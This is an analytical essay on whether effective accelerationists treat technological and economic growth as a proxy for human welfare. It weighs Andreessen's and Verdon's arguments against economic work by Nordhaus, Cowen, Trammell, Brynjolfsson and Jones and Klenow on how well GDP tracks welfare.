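# Techno-capital growth as a proxy for human welfare

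## What do effective accelerationists say growth is for?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose supporters want technological and economic growth, above all in artificial intelligence, to go as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it there in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a company, Extropic, to build a new kind of AI hardware. By then the movement's admirers included Silicon Valley founders and investors, among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

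Much of e/acc's thinking is based on the "techno-capital machine", a name for markets and technology driving each other's growth. Andreessen (2023) takes the phrase from the British philosopher Nick Land in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. His account is roughly that trade lets people specialise and new techniques let them make more with less, so prices fall. Buyers then have money left over and want other things. Entrepreneurs hire people and install machines to meet this demand, and some find further techniques in the process. Andreessen thinks this has been going on for hundreds of years and need never stop.

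Supporters track the machine's progress by economic output, energy use and computing power. "Techno-capital growth" means growth in all three. For energy, Verdon uses the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic ranking of civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses that of its galaxy. Andreessen wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times as much. Computing power is included because he names intelligence and energy as the machine's two basic resources, and computing power is the part of machine intelligence that people can count and buy.

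The usual measure of output is real GDP, the value of the goods and services a country produces for final use, corrected for price changes. Statisticians therefore count a loaf of bread but not the flour that went into it. Because of the price correction, real GDP stays the same if bakers sell the same hundred loaves at twice the price.

Human welfare, as distinct from growth, is how well people's lives go, judged by their health, lifespan, freedom, what they can consume and what they report about their own lives. No single instrument measures all of that, so people who care about welfare often track something easier to measure, called a proxy. The goal behind the proxy is the true objective. For example, a head teacher who wants children to understand mathematics might track their exam marks. The marks are her proxy, and the children's understanding is her true objective.

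E/acc's leading writers disagree more than their shared slogans suggest about whether techno-capital growth is meant to be a proxy for human welfare. Whether it is a good proxy is a separate question that depends on facts about economies.

### Growth as a means to better lives

Andreessen intends growth as a proxy for human welfare, or something close to it. His manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" for readers to study, headed by the accounts of Beff Jezos and of Verdon's co-author, the still pseudonymous bayeslord. But nearly all his reasons for wanting growth concern people. He credits technology with curing hunger, cold, darkness and disease. He calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and says it works for us. His hopes for space are also about people, since he thinks the world's population could grow to fifty billion or more, and then far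 beyond that as humans settle other planets.

Strictly speaking, he claims more than that growth is a proxy. A proxy may simply rise and fall along with the goal, as marks do with understanding. Andreessen thinks growth *causes* welfare, that "everything good is downstream of growth", and if he is right a government could aim at growth and leave welfare to follow. Four claims connect the one to the other:

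- Innovators keep little of the value they create. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the figure that creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, which leaves 98% for everybody else.
- Wages follow productivity. Employers pay workers according to what their labour adds to output, so technology that raises output per worker also raises pay.
- Comparative advantage keeps people employed. Even someone who is best at everything gains by concentrating on a few things and buying the rest from others. Andreessen infers that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology.
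- More energy means better lives, for more people.

Economists can test each of the four.

### Growth as the aim

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published fifteen months before the manifesto, gives a very different justification for growth, which starts from thermodynamics and relies on the concepts of free energy and entropy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy in petrol or sunlight. Entropy is, loosely, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no more work, such as the heat in lukewarm exhaust.

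Effective accelerationists argue that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy. They take this idea, called dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England. They think life began this way, and that organisms replicate because two use more free energy than one. Intelligence, in their account, is the same process on a shorter timescale, since an animal that spots patterns finds more food. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whichever meta-organisms can use them. They argue that central planners cannot replace capitalism because planners see too little of the system, model it too crudely and can be corrupted at the top.

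Effective accelerationists recommend following the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of civilisations that capture more free energy. They reserve no place for humans in this process. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies altogether to reach the stars. They compare the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

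Verdon does not always talk like this. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the movement's goals and read out four from an earlier e/acc post. One was to increase human flourishing through a growing population and economy. The others were more energy, artificial general intelligence and travel between the stars. Verdon also often promises longer and healthier lives. So a casual reader could think he and Andreessen are saying the same thing, and as long as growth and human welfare rise together, it makes little practical difference which of them you follow.

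In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 podcast interview, the physicist Steve Hsu asked Verdon to imagine aliens who visit our part of the galaxy and find some apes that have built cities and launched a few probes. When the aliens return later, they find a civilisation capturing half the energy of its sun. Hsu suggested that this is success by e/acc's standard, and that it is quite a different goal from making the apes happy. Asked whether that was a fair account of what e/accs want, Verdon answered, "Yeah, totally," though he added that it didn't mean leaving our brains behind.

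In the same interview, Verdon explained to Hsu why he won't use happiness as the measure. On his account, pain is a signal that you may be about to die, and heartbreak is a signal that you are less likely to pass on your genes. He concludes that pleasure and pain are noisy, biased estimates of how likely you are to persist, and that people who maximise the estimate end up with slot machines, drugs and TikTok. He would rather maximise persistence itself and measure progress by the capture of free energy. The argument is rather good as far as it goes, but it reverses Andreessen's view that growth serves human welfare. Verdon treats felt welfare as an unreliable proxy for the true objective, which is the persistence and growth of civilisation.

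Verdon's views had shifted somewhat by the 2026 interview, mostly on politics. He told John Greer, who was working with Hsu on a documentary and asked some of the questions, that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks "a balance is important". He allowed that some AI regulation might be acceptable one day, but opposed every current proposal. The shift is smaller than it sounds, because he had already told Fridman in 2023 that the best arrangement lies somewhere between centralisation and decentralisation, and that e/acc pushed for decentralisation because everyone else was pushing for centralisation. He also said he had invented the character Beff Jezos to occupy the opposite extreme to AI pessimism, so some posts from 2022 may not have been meant literally.

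He has not changed his view of what growth is for. He now draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston as well as on England, and speaks of maximising the "coherence time" of civilisation, meaning how long it holds together. He wants people to ask how humans can be aligned with the persistence of machines, as well as the reverse. He also gives something like a formula, in which the power a civilisation uses, multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, equals its total intelligence, "which to me is the ultimate good".

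### What the physics supports

The thermodynamic argument does start from real physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, traces it to England's paper *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeals to the work of Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks on systems away from equilibrium. The relevant result concerns a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. Take any detailed path the system might follow, and then the same path run backwards, like a film in reverse. The two probabilities are related by

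P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

where Q is the heat the system gives off on the forward path and k is a constant of nature. A process that gives off a lot of heat is vastly more likely than its own reversal. Burning paper turns to ash, and nobody has seen ash turn back into paper.

Verdon needs more than this. He told Fridman that arrangements of matter which acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely", and that is a comparison between two different futures, where the equation compares one future with its own reversal. To get the comparison he wants, write the equation for two paths, A and B, that begin from the same state, and divide:

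P(A) / P(B) = [R(A) / R(B)] × exp((Q_A − Q_B) / kT)

Here R(A) and R(B) are the probabilities of the two paths run backwards. The exponential on the right is the factor Verdon has in mind, and it does favour the path that dissipates more. But the factor in square brackets can favour the other path just as strongly. A sheet of paper on a desk would give off far more heat by burning than by lying there, but it may lie there for a century because, without a match, almost no path leads to fire. More dissipation makes a future more likely *if other things are equal*, and nobody has shown that they are equal for rival ways of running a civilisation.

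Verdon and bayeslord also added the step from molecules to companies and states themselves. Even if England is entirely right about how life started, it is unclear what that implies for the choice between a lightly and a heavily regulated economy.

There is also a slip in the wording, and I suspect the argument depends on it more than on the equation. Early in the notes, the favoured futures are those in which matter converts free energy into *entropy*, but when Verdon and bayeslord later state e/acc's aim, civilisation is converting free energy into *utility*. The theorem includes entropy, which is a physical quantity, but not utility. A forest fire converts free energy into entropy very quickly, so if we don't consider it progress, we must be judging progress by something other than thermodynamics.

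### From what is likely to what is good

Even if the physics held and the future probably belonged to bigger civilisations that use more energy, that wouldn't show that such a future is good. Verdon summarised e/acc to Fridman by saying that thermodynamic adaptation got us here, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". The second claim is about value, and it doesn't follow from the first, which is only about what happened. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that statements about what *is* the case can't establish what *ought* to be without a premise about value.

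A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same objection using the example of a sick mother. Her doctor could treat her cancer but declines, saying that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. He may be right about the biology, but that gives her no reason to die.

One reply Verdon could give, which he put to Fridman, is that we have a kind of responsibility to extend the process because it produced us. But the process also produced smallpox, and people did not feel disloyal for eradicating it.

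Verdon also suggests that resistance is pointless, telling Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress. If so, a movement for acceleration is unnecessary. But he plainly doesn't believe this about our own civilisation, because in the same conversation he describes a world government that takes over the top AI laboratories, controls the population through a single powerful AI and stifles progress until an asteroid arrives. Perhaps he means that growth prevails across many civilisations over long periods, although any one of them can fail. That would be consistent, but the "will of the universe" would then be fulfilled whether or not ours succeeded.

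Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is more promising because it starts from a wish most people already have, that they and the things they love will last, rather than trying to derive a value from physics. It adds that whoever stands still will be outcompeted. But Verdon himself tells Hsu that there is a trade-off. A species that stays as it is loses fitness and dies out, while one that changes fast enough to keep up loses "mutual information" with what it was, so that eventually you can learn very little about the ancestor from the descendant. Someone who wants her grandchildren to live well needs to know how much of what she cares about would survive those changes, not just that something will persist, and total energy capture doesn't measure this.

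Finally, he could appeal to objectivity, since he says that energy capture is objective from a physicist's standpoint and suffering isn't. Energy is easier to measure than suffering, but that doesn't make it what matters, just as it doesn't for temperature, which is easier still to measure. The origin of pain doesn't settle its importance either. Doctors treat pain in the last week of a terminal illness even though it carries no useful information about survival.

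### The "zombie" claim

Most people would think it a waste if a civilisation of machines captured the light of whole stars but felt nothing. Verdon and bayeslord anticipate this worry in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They add that there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligences, since these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones.

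In philosophy, a zombie behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experience. If effective accelerationists mean zombies in this sense, their claim can't be right. Natural selection acts on differences in behaviour and energy use, and a conscious being and its zombie twin don't differ in either. So they must mean something weaker, that any system able to compete at the highest level will turn out to need experience to do so.

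Brains use a lot of energy, and if consciousness comes with the more elaborate ones, it may well be useful enough to justify that energy. But evolution had only neurons to work with and had to build on existing animals. Engineers don't have those limits, and the route that worked for mammals may be one of many. If a machine without experience could do the same job with less power, the thermodynamic argument would favour that machine.

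Verdon's zombie claim is a guess that nobody has offered a way to test, and his own examples do little to support it. He counts companies among the meta-organisms that compete successfully for resources, but few people think a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel. He told Hsu that AI on quantum computers is "absolutely not a human form of intelligence", and he looks forward to machines that aren't trying to be human-like in any way. The less these minds resemble ours, the less we can infer from the human case about whether they are conscious. He also said in 2026 that the question of machine consciousness is only now becoming a serious debate, which is hard to reconcile with the notes' assurance that there is "no need to worry".

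### Minds that are not human

The best defence of growth as an aim in itself rests on welfare rather than thermodynamics. Most people accept that a dog's pain matters even though the dog isn't human. If some future machine can suffer or enjoy its existence, then disregarding it because it runs on silicon looks like prejudice, and Verdon's comparison with Earth-centred astronomy becomes somewhat persuasive. A very large civilisation of such minds might contain far more good life than Earth ever has, and anyone who gave that possibility no weight would need to explain why.

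I think this reply is serious, but Verdon can't use it as things stand. It counts machines because of how their lives go *for them*, a measure he rejects when he calls pleasure and pain noisy estimators. Anyone who adopts the reply has to return to welfare as the standard instead of energy capture, and growth is again a proxy that might fail. The same increase in machine minds and their energy use could mean more flourishing, misery on an unprecedented scale, or neither if the zombie claim is wrong.

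The reply also changes the question from whether growth is good for human beings to whether it is good for all the minds there will ever be. These questions can have opposite answers. A galaxy of contented machines with no people left in it would be a very good outcome by the wider standard but a total loss for human welfare, and it would break Andreessen's promise that the machine works for us.

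## Why should more output mean better lives?

Andreessen's belief that good things follow from growth is close to what economics students learn in their first year. James Pethokoukis defended the manifesto on those grounds in Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. Better technology raises productivity, higher productivity makes the economy grow, and growth raises incomes over the long run. He quoted a popular textbook in which the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw says that long-run growth matters more to a nation's economic well-being than unemployment, inflation or anything else macroeconomists study.

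So far we have linked technology to income. We need a further argument to link income to welfare, and the standard one starts with how people shop.

### What prices reveal

Suppose a coffee costs $3 and a sandwich $6, and a customer buys some of each every week. If one more sandwich were worth more to her than two coffees, she would give up two coffees and buy it. If it were worth less, she would do the opposite. She stops adjusting when one more sandwich is worth two coffees to her, which is the ratio of the prices. Other customers face the same prices and adjust the same way, so they all end up valuing one more sandwich at two more coffees, even if some are much hungrier than others.

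This lets economists add up unlike things. If coffee takes 20% of everyone's spending and the quantity of coffee rises by 1%, buyers would give up about 0.2% of their spending to have the extra coffee. Doing the same for every good and adding the results gives

real growth = Σ (good's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

If people spend 60% of their money on food and 40% on clothes, a 2% rise in food and a 5% rise in clothes give growth of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%. Statisticians update the shares as spending shifts. Strictly, the formula defines growth in real consumption, and real GDP is roughly what real consumption would be if nobody saved.

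Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, begins *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) with the best case for real GDP, though most of the essay attacks it. He explains that the formula is exact provided that everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are *homothetic*. Homothetic preferences mean that someone with twice your budget, facing the same prices, would buy twice as much of everything, so the shares of spending don't change with income. A single function U of the quantities can then represent everyone's satisfaction, and it doubles whenever all the quantities double.

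The proof is short. Write x for the quantity of a good, g for its growth rate and U′ for the rise in U from one more unit of it. Because shoppers adjust until prices are proportional to U′, we can put U′ in place of the price when we work out the spending shares:

real growth = Σ (U′ × x × g) / Σ (U′ × x)

The numerator is the rate at which U rises, since each quantity goes up by x × g. The denominator equals U, by Euler's theorem for functions that double when their inputs double. So real growth equals the growth rate of U.

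Because U only ranks bundles of goods, the theorem guarantees only that a higher figure goes with a bundle people prefer, not that 3% growth makes people 3% happier. The argument also depends on consumers being free to choose. In a 2024 post on Econlib, the economist Pierre Lemieux points out that if a government orders more steel and less wheat, prices stop matching what consumers want, and GDP then reflects the rulers' preferences. He also imagines real GDP growing by 10% while all the growth goes to the king and everyone else gets poorer. The formula gives each dollar the same weight whoever spends it, so the result would be the same if everybody had gained.

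### Who gets the value of an invention?

Andreessen responds to the example of the king by citing the Yale economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2% of the value their technology creates. Nordhaus had asked whether better technology mostly raises the innovator's profits or lowers prices for everyone else.

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes Nordhaus's method. He modeled the profits that innovators earn beyond a normal return on investment and risk, and fitted the model to American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gain from an innovation in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea or overtake it.

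An invention that saves society $100 every year forever shows how these two numbers lead to his answer. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on. Future money is worth less than money today, and a discount rate of 9% a year reproduces Nordhaus's result. At that rate, the inventor's income is worth about $26 today and all the savings are worth about $1,211, so the inventor gets 2.2% of the value.

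That low share fits with another fact Nordhaus cites. Over about forty years, American non-financial corporations earned an average after-tax return of 5.9% a year on their capital, very close to what that capital cost them. If innovators had kept a large part of the value of their work, those profits should have been higher. In his revised paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus again estimated that innovators kept a minuscule fraction of that value.

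But the 2.2% that innovators kept is an average. Nobody can own the knowledge behind a weather forecast, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep much of what its drug is worth. The estimate also covers a period when competitors could usually catch up, and a firm with an AI system that nobody else could match might keep a lot more. Nordhaus didn't examine who received the other 97.8%, so it could have gone mostly to wealthy customers. He also didn't subtract harm to people outside the market. Andreessen can fairly use the estimate against the charge that inventors pocket the benefits of technology, but not to show how widely people share them.

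### Counting what people get for free

Much of the value that innovators create but don't keep becomes consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they paid. Someone who would have paid $40 for reading glasses and gets them for $10 has a surplus of $30, but only the $10 enters GDP.

Growth figures can capture what buyers gain when an existing good gets cheaper. If the price of glasses falls and people buy more of them, the extra quantity counts towards growth, and a statistician who followed every small step of the price fall would record the whole gain. New goods are harder to measure because there is no earlier quantity to compare with, and growth figures miss any surplus that buyers enjoy at the first price. Free goods add nothing to growth, however much people use them, because their share of spending is zero.

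In *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) tried to put a value on such goods. They gave each of 2,885 American Facebook users one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment, set at random at one of twelve levels from $1 to $1,000. To discourage careless answers, they carried out the choices of one in every 200 participants and checked online that those who had agreed to give up Facebook stayed off it. They estimated that the median user would need $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month.

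That comes to $506 a year per user, or about $102 billion for 202 million American users. Adding this to national income raises average growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried a method that starts from the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, and got 0.11 points. Official growth averaged 1.83% a year over the period, so either figure is large for one website. For improvements in smartphones, they got a much larger 0.63 points a year, using a laboratory study in the Netherlands of how much money people would accept to give up their phone cameras.

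They also give an example in which GDP falls even though people are better off. Suppose a million people each buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone one year, and the next year they buy only a $300 phone with an equally good camera built in. They take the same pictures and each keep $200, so consumer surplus rises by $200 million while spending on these devices falls by the same amount. The buyers will probably spend the savings on something else, which restores total spending, but unless statisticians treat the new phone as a better product, they will miss that people now have these other purchases as well as a camera.

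I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the price at which nobody would want Facebook, they left out the responses at $1 and $1,000. Including them raises the estimated gain between 2003 and 2017 from $231 billion to $1,013 billion. Adding up the answers is also a problem, because each user was deciding whether to leave while her friends stayed, and she might ask for much less if they all left together. Verdon would add that people also pay for slot machines, so paying for something doesn't prove that it improves their lives. But the basic point still holds, since almost nobody thinks that maps, messages and encyclopedias became worthless when they became free.

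### Cowen's case for growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a fuller moral case for growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he summarised for Cato Unbound (2019). Most policies help some people and hurt others, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen therefore looks for a case where the weighing hardly matters. Nearly everyone would be better off living in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and better off in Denmark today than in 1930. If a much richer society is better for almost everybody, he argues, we can endorse the high rate of sustainable growth that produces it.

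Much of the force of this argument comes from compounding. Growth of 1% a year multiplies income by 2.7 over a century, and growth of 2% multiplies it by 7.2. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been about as well off as Mexicans. Small differences in growth therefore matter a great deal to anyone who cares about people in the distant future, as Cowen thinks we should. Lemieux, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, points out that if we discount future lives at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 39 billion lives in five hundred years.

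But Cowen wants governments to maximise "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP. *The Clear and Comprehensive Case for Growth* (Schwarz, 2019) quotes his definition of it as "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period". It includes everything in GDP as well as leisure, work done in the home and a pleasant environment. He also requires growth to be sustainable, which rules out a boom that would wreck civilisation, and to respect human rights that are close to absolute. For example, he wouldn't kill a baby to gain $5 billion of GDP, even though that would pay for a new house for each of 25,000 poor families.

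Cowen's case also rests on more than happiness. He thinks someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. The strong reasons come from caring about many things, such as creativity, discovery and tolerance, which he believes richer societies have more of. A reader who doubts that wealth brings those things, or who doesn't value them much, should find his argument for further growth in rich countries much weaker.

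Lemieux objects that people will never agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus. They would have to decide, for example, how many hours of leisure are worth one wetland. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable conditions, no method can combine everyone's preferences into a consistent ranking for society. Cowen replies, in effect, that the weights given to each good don't matter when the gap is as wide as the one between Denmark and Burkina Faso. That seems right, but the outcomes of most policies differ by much less.

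The compounding argument also depends on a lasting change in the *rate* of growth. A reform that makes a country 5% richer once leaves it only 5% richer a century later than it would otherwise have been. Cowen concedes that economists know much more about how to damage growth than how to raise it, and his greatest worry is that improvements may fade and things return to where they were. The economist Robin Hanson accepts Cowen's main claims but complains, in his Overcoming Bias post *Stubborn Attachments*, that Cowen severely neglects their implications and offers little concrete advice on how to raise long-run growth.

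The argument has a less obvious gap. The comparison is between societies that exist or once existed (Denmark, Burkina Faso and Denmark in 1930), but Cowen wants to use it to choose among possible futures, most of which will never exist.

### Faults that better statistics could repair

Trammell's essay is about that gap, which he separates from the usual complaints about GDP. One of these complaints is that GDP leaves out unpaid housework. If you eat in a restaurant, the cook's work counts towards GDP, but if you cook the same meal at home, only the ingredients do. GDP also leaves out free websites, and improvements in leisure, health or the weather that nobody buys.

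Trammell regards all of these as only measurement problems. A statistician could estimate what home cooking is worth, or ask people what they would pay for better weather, and add the results to GDP. Projects such as GDP-B do this, and Wealth Plus is a wish list for more of it. In *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity*, Cowen told the journalist Nick Gillespie to think of Wealth Plus as a "modified and improved GDP" that for many purposes will behave like GDP.

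Enough repairs of this kind would make real GDP a perfect index if we all had the same homothetic preferences, but we don't. As Trammell notes, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Once shares of spending depend on income, there is no single U for statisticians to measure, however good their surveys are. Any broader index that includes real GDP, such as Wealth Plus, has the same problem.

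### Food and string quartets

Trammell uses an imaginary economy that at first produces only food to show what can go wrong. Food output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. People like quartets, but once there are a fair number of performances, that number grows by only 1% a year. Food output keeps growing at 5%.

Everyone is better off, since they have the same food and some music as well. Yet measured growth falls, because it is now an average of food's 5% growth and music's 1%, weighted by spending. It keeps falling because, in Trammell's model, people can get only so much satisfaction from one kind of good. As food becomes very plentiful, another loaf is worth almost nothing, and people spend more and more of their money on music, which is still scarce.

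For one simple version of his model, take the satisfaction from a quantity c of either good to be

u(c) = M − 1/(c + 1/M)

which starts at zero and climbs towards a ceiling of M. When c is large, one more unit adds about 1/c² to satisfaction, and this determines the price. Spending on a good is price times quantity, so it is proportional to 1/c. Spending on quartets therefore rises relative to spending on food by about 4% a year, the difference between their growth rates, and the ratio doubles roughly every eighteen years. Starting from a year in which people spend equally on both:

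| Years later | Share of spending on quartets | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 67% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 80% | 1.8% |
| 54 | 89% | 1.4% |

GDP growth eventually approaches 1%. Over the first fifty years in the table, real GDP rises to about 2.9 times its starting level. If nobody had invented the quartet, it would have risen to 11.5 times that level. Yet people in both worlds end up with 11.5 times as much food as they started with, and people in the world with the quartet also have music, even though their GDP grows much less.

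If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further because their quantity is shrinking. The country ends up with the same food it would have had if quartets had never existed, and nothing else, but its real GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the route an economy took as well as on what people have at the end. A government that wanted the highest possible growth would do best to prevent the quartet from being invented.

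### Countries, decades and possible futures

People in richer countries really do live better, which is an obvious objection to this criticism of GDP. Trammell agrees that they do, and would almost always choose to be dropped into a high-GDP country over a low-GDP one, and into a high-GDP year over a low-GDP one in the same place. But he denies that we can infer from this which of two possible *technology paths* to hope for. Given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

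To show that both things can be true, he extends the example to a long list of goods, each growing more slowly than the one before. Food grows at 5% a year, quartets at 2.5%, haircuts at 1.67%, and so on. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods will be invented. If inventors stop at the nth good, spending shifts towards that good over time and long-run growth settles at 5/n per cent. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers long-run growth, so across possible futures, higher welfare always comes with lower long-run GDP growth.

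Suppose an economist in this world wants to know whether GDP is a good guide to welfare. She compares countries and finds that those with higher GDP can afford more of every good. She compares neighbouring years and finds that a bad harvest or a recession lowers both GDP and welfare. She also finds that as GDP rose over the centuries, people gained new goods and more of the old ones. Her evidence is sound, but she would still be wrong to conclude that a future with faster growth is a better one, because she has only seen the path her world took.

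Cowen makes the same kind of comparison as she does. Much of Andreessen's case also rests on this kind of comparison, since two centuries of growth and improvement belong to a single path. Both may still be right about the future, but they need a reason to think that the technologies that raise GDP fastest also help people most.

### How often would this happen?

Trammell admits that his list is rigged, because later inventions need not grow more slowly. Semiconductors, a recent invention, have grown much faster than musical performances. He still offers two reasons why variety might slow growth. More kinds of goods mean fewer researchers improving each one. And where producers learn by doing, output of a new and expensive product may grow more slowly than output of one that is past the prototype stage.

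He also has a model in which one good after another becomes infinitely abundant but real GDP growth stays constant, because people shift their spending to new goods. Good number n becomes free, in unlimited quantity, at time n. By then people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce, much as readers can now open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like but pay for new books. If i is the time left until a good becomes free, its share of spending is −4i log i and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i log i). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good. Adding up over all the goods people buy, with i running from 0 to 1, gives a constant growth rate of 4, or 400% per unit of time.

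*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) models an economy in which a constant number of new goods arrive each period. Measured growth in this economy can be positive without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

These models show that welfare and growth *can* diverge across technology paths. Trammell's claim that they often do is a judgement, because working out how often would require probabilities for all the paths technology might take, and he thinks it next to impossible to find probabilities that everyone would accept. Some evidence suggests that the underlying problem is large in practice, though it needn't always make GDP look too low. David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein studied the long-run shift of economies towards industries with slow productivity growth, and found that if rising incomes cause the shift, it matters roughly twice as much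 for welfare as standard measures imply.

GDP remains a good guide to recessions and many ordinary policies despite this argument, because the range of goods hardly changes over a year or two. The argument matters most for deciding what technologies to build over the coming decades, which is where effective accelerationists most want to use growth as a guide. Trammell applies it to a world where robots can make everything, including more robots. He would expect growth to explode if preferences were homothetic. As things are, he sees about a one-half chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, partly because something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, might come to dominate spending. In that case, banning people from renting out beaches would make GDP growth take off again but leave people worse off.

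Andreessen could reply that he cares about abundance, not a statistic. That would be a good reply, and Trammell's argument is not a case against technology, since it allows that a burst of invention could do people far more good than the growth figures show. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* presents his work this way. But anyone who gives this reply has given up real GDP as the proxy and needs another.

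Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose one that uses what people will pay to avoid dying. If workers accept an extra $1,000 to take on an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them together accept $10 million for one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It is roughly the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the satisfaction they get from one more dollar. The value of a life can be observed in wages. The worth of an extra dollar can't, but under standard assumptions about saving it changes each year by people's rate of impatience minus the interest rate. So

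growth in lifetime satisfaction = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

This method doesn't require anyone to list the goods people buy or decide how to weight them, so it can handle new inventions. For the United States, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime satisfaction may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations from consumption suggest that it about doubled. But the result depends heavily on the interest rate. They used the rate on short-term government debt, and if the right rate is four percentage points higher, the same method implies that satisfaction has fallen by more than half. Four points a year compound to a factor of more than twenty over eighty years, so a modest error in the rate can cancel a fivefold gain.

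## Have people's lives improved as economies grew?

Real GDP has flaws, but we can check directly whether people's lifespans, consumption and how they feel have improved as output rose. For the reasons Trammell gives, this record can't show which future technology path would be best, but it does show how closely growth and welfare have moved together so far.

### Four parts of life in one number

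In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) compare welfare across countries using a thought experiment similar to one the philosopher John Rawls used to think about justice. Someone is about to live a whole life as a random person in some country, without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, how hard he will work or how early he will die. France's welfare score, for example, is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random American life as attractive to him as a random life in France.

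To work it out, they need to say how good a year of life is. They use

u = ū + log C + v(ℓ)

where C is the year's consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of the year's leisure, and the constant ū settles how much better it is to be alive than dead. In the simplest version, lifetime welfare is the average value of a year multiplied by life expectancy. The score λ then splits into four parts:

log λ = [(e − e_US) / e_US] × u + log(c / c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

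The measure combines life expectancy (e), average consumption (c), leisure and inequality (σ², the variance of log consumption). Inequality lowers measured welfare because the measure uses the logarithm of consumption. A person with an equal chance of consuming $10,000 or $90,000 a year would be just as happy with a guaranteed $30,000, even though the average of the two amounts is $50,000.

In 2005, France's GDP per person was 67% of the American figure and its consumption per person was only 60%, but Jones and Klenow estimate its welfare at 92%. Part of the difference comes from life expectancy, which was about 80 years in France and 77 in the United States. Jones and Klenow choose ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million, or 170 years of consumption. Someone that age has about forty years left, so each year is worth roughly four years of consumption.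 Three extra years is 4% more life, which is therefore worth about 16% more consumption and raises France from 60% to about 70%. The French also worked much less (535 hours a year per person, against 877) and shared consumption more equally, and each of these adds roughly another ten points.

Across the 13 countries for which Jones and Klenow had detailed household surveys, their measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, yet the median gap between the two is about 35%. Both can be true because incomes differ so much between countries. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing*, a study of wellbeing in 22 countries, gives GDP per person as $1,326 in Tanzania and $80,412 in the United States, about sixty times as much. A 35% gap hardly matters when comparing those two countries, but it would obscure the difference between France and the United States.

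The correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because the welfare measure starts from consumption, which makes up most of GDP. The measure's adjustments for factors such as life expectancy and inequality are better evidence. They mostly widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because people in poor countries die younger and often live with extreme inequality. Western Europe rises from 67% of the US level in GDP per person to about 85% in welfare, but most of Africa, Latin America and southern Asia falls further behind. GDP per person therefore tends to understate how much better life is in rich countries than in poor ones.

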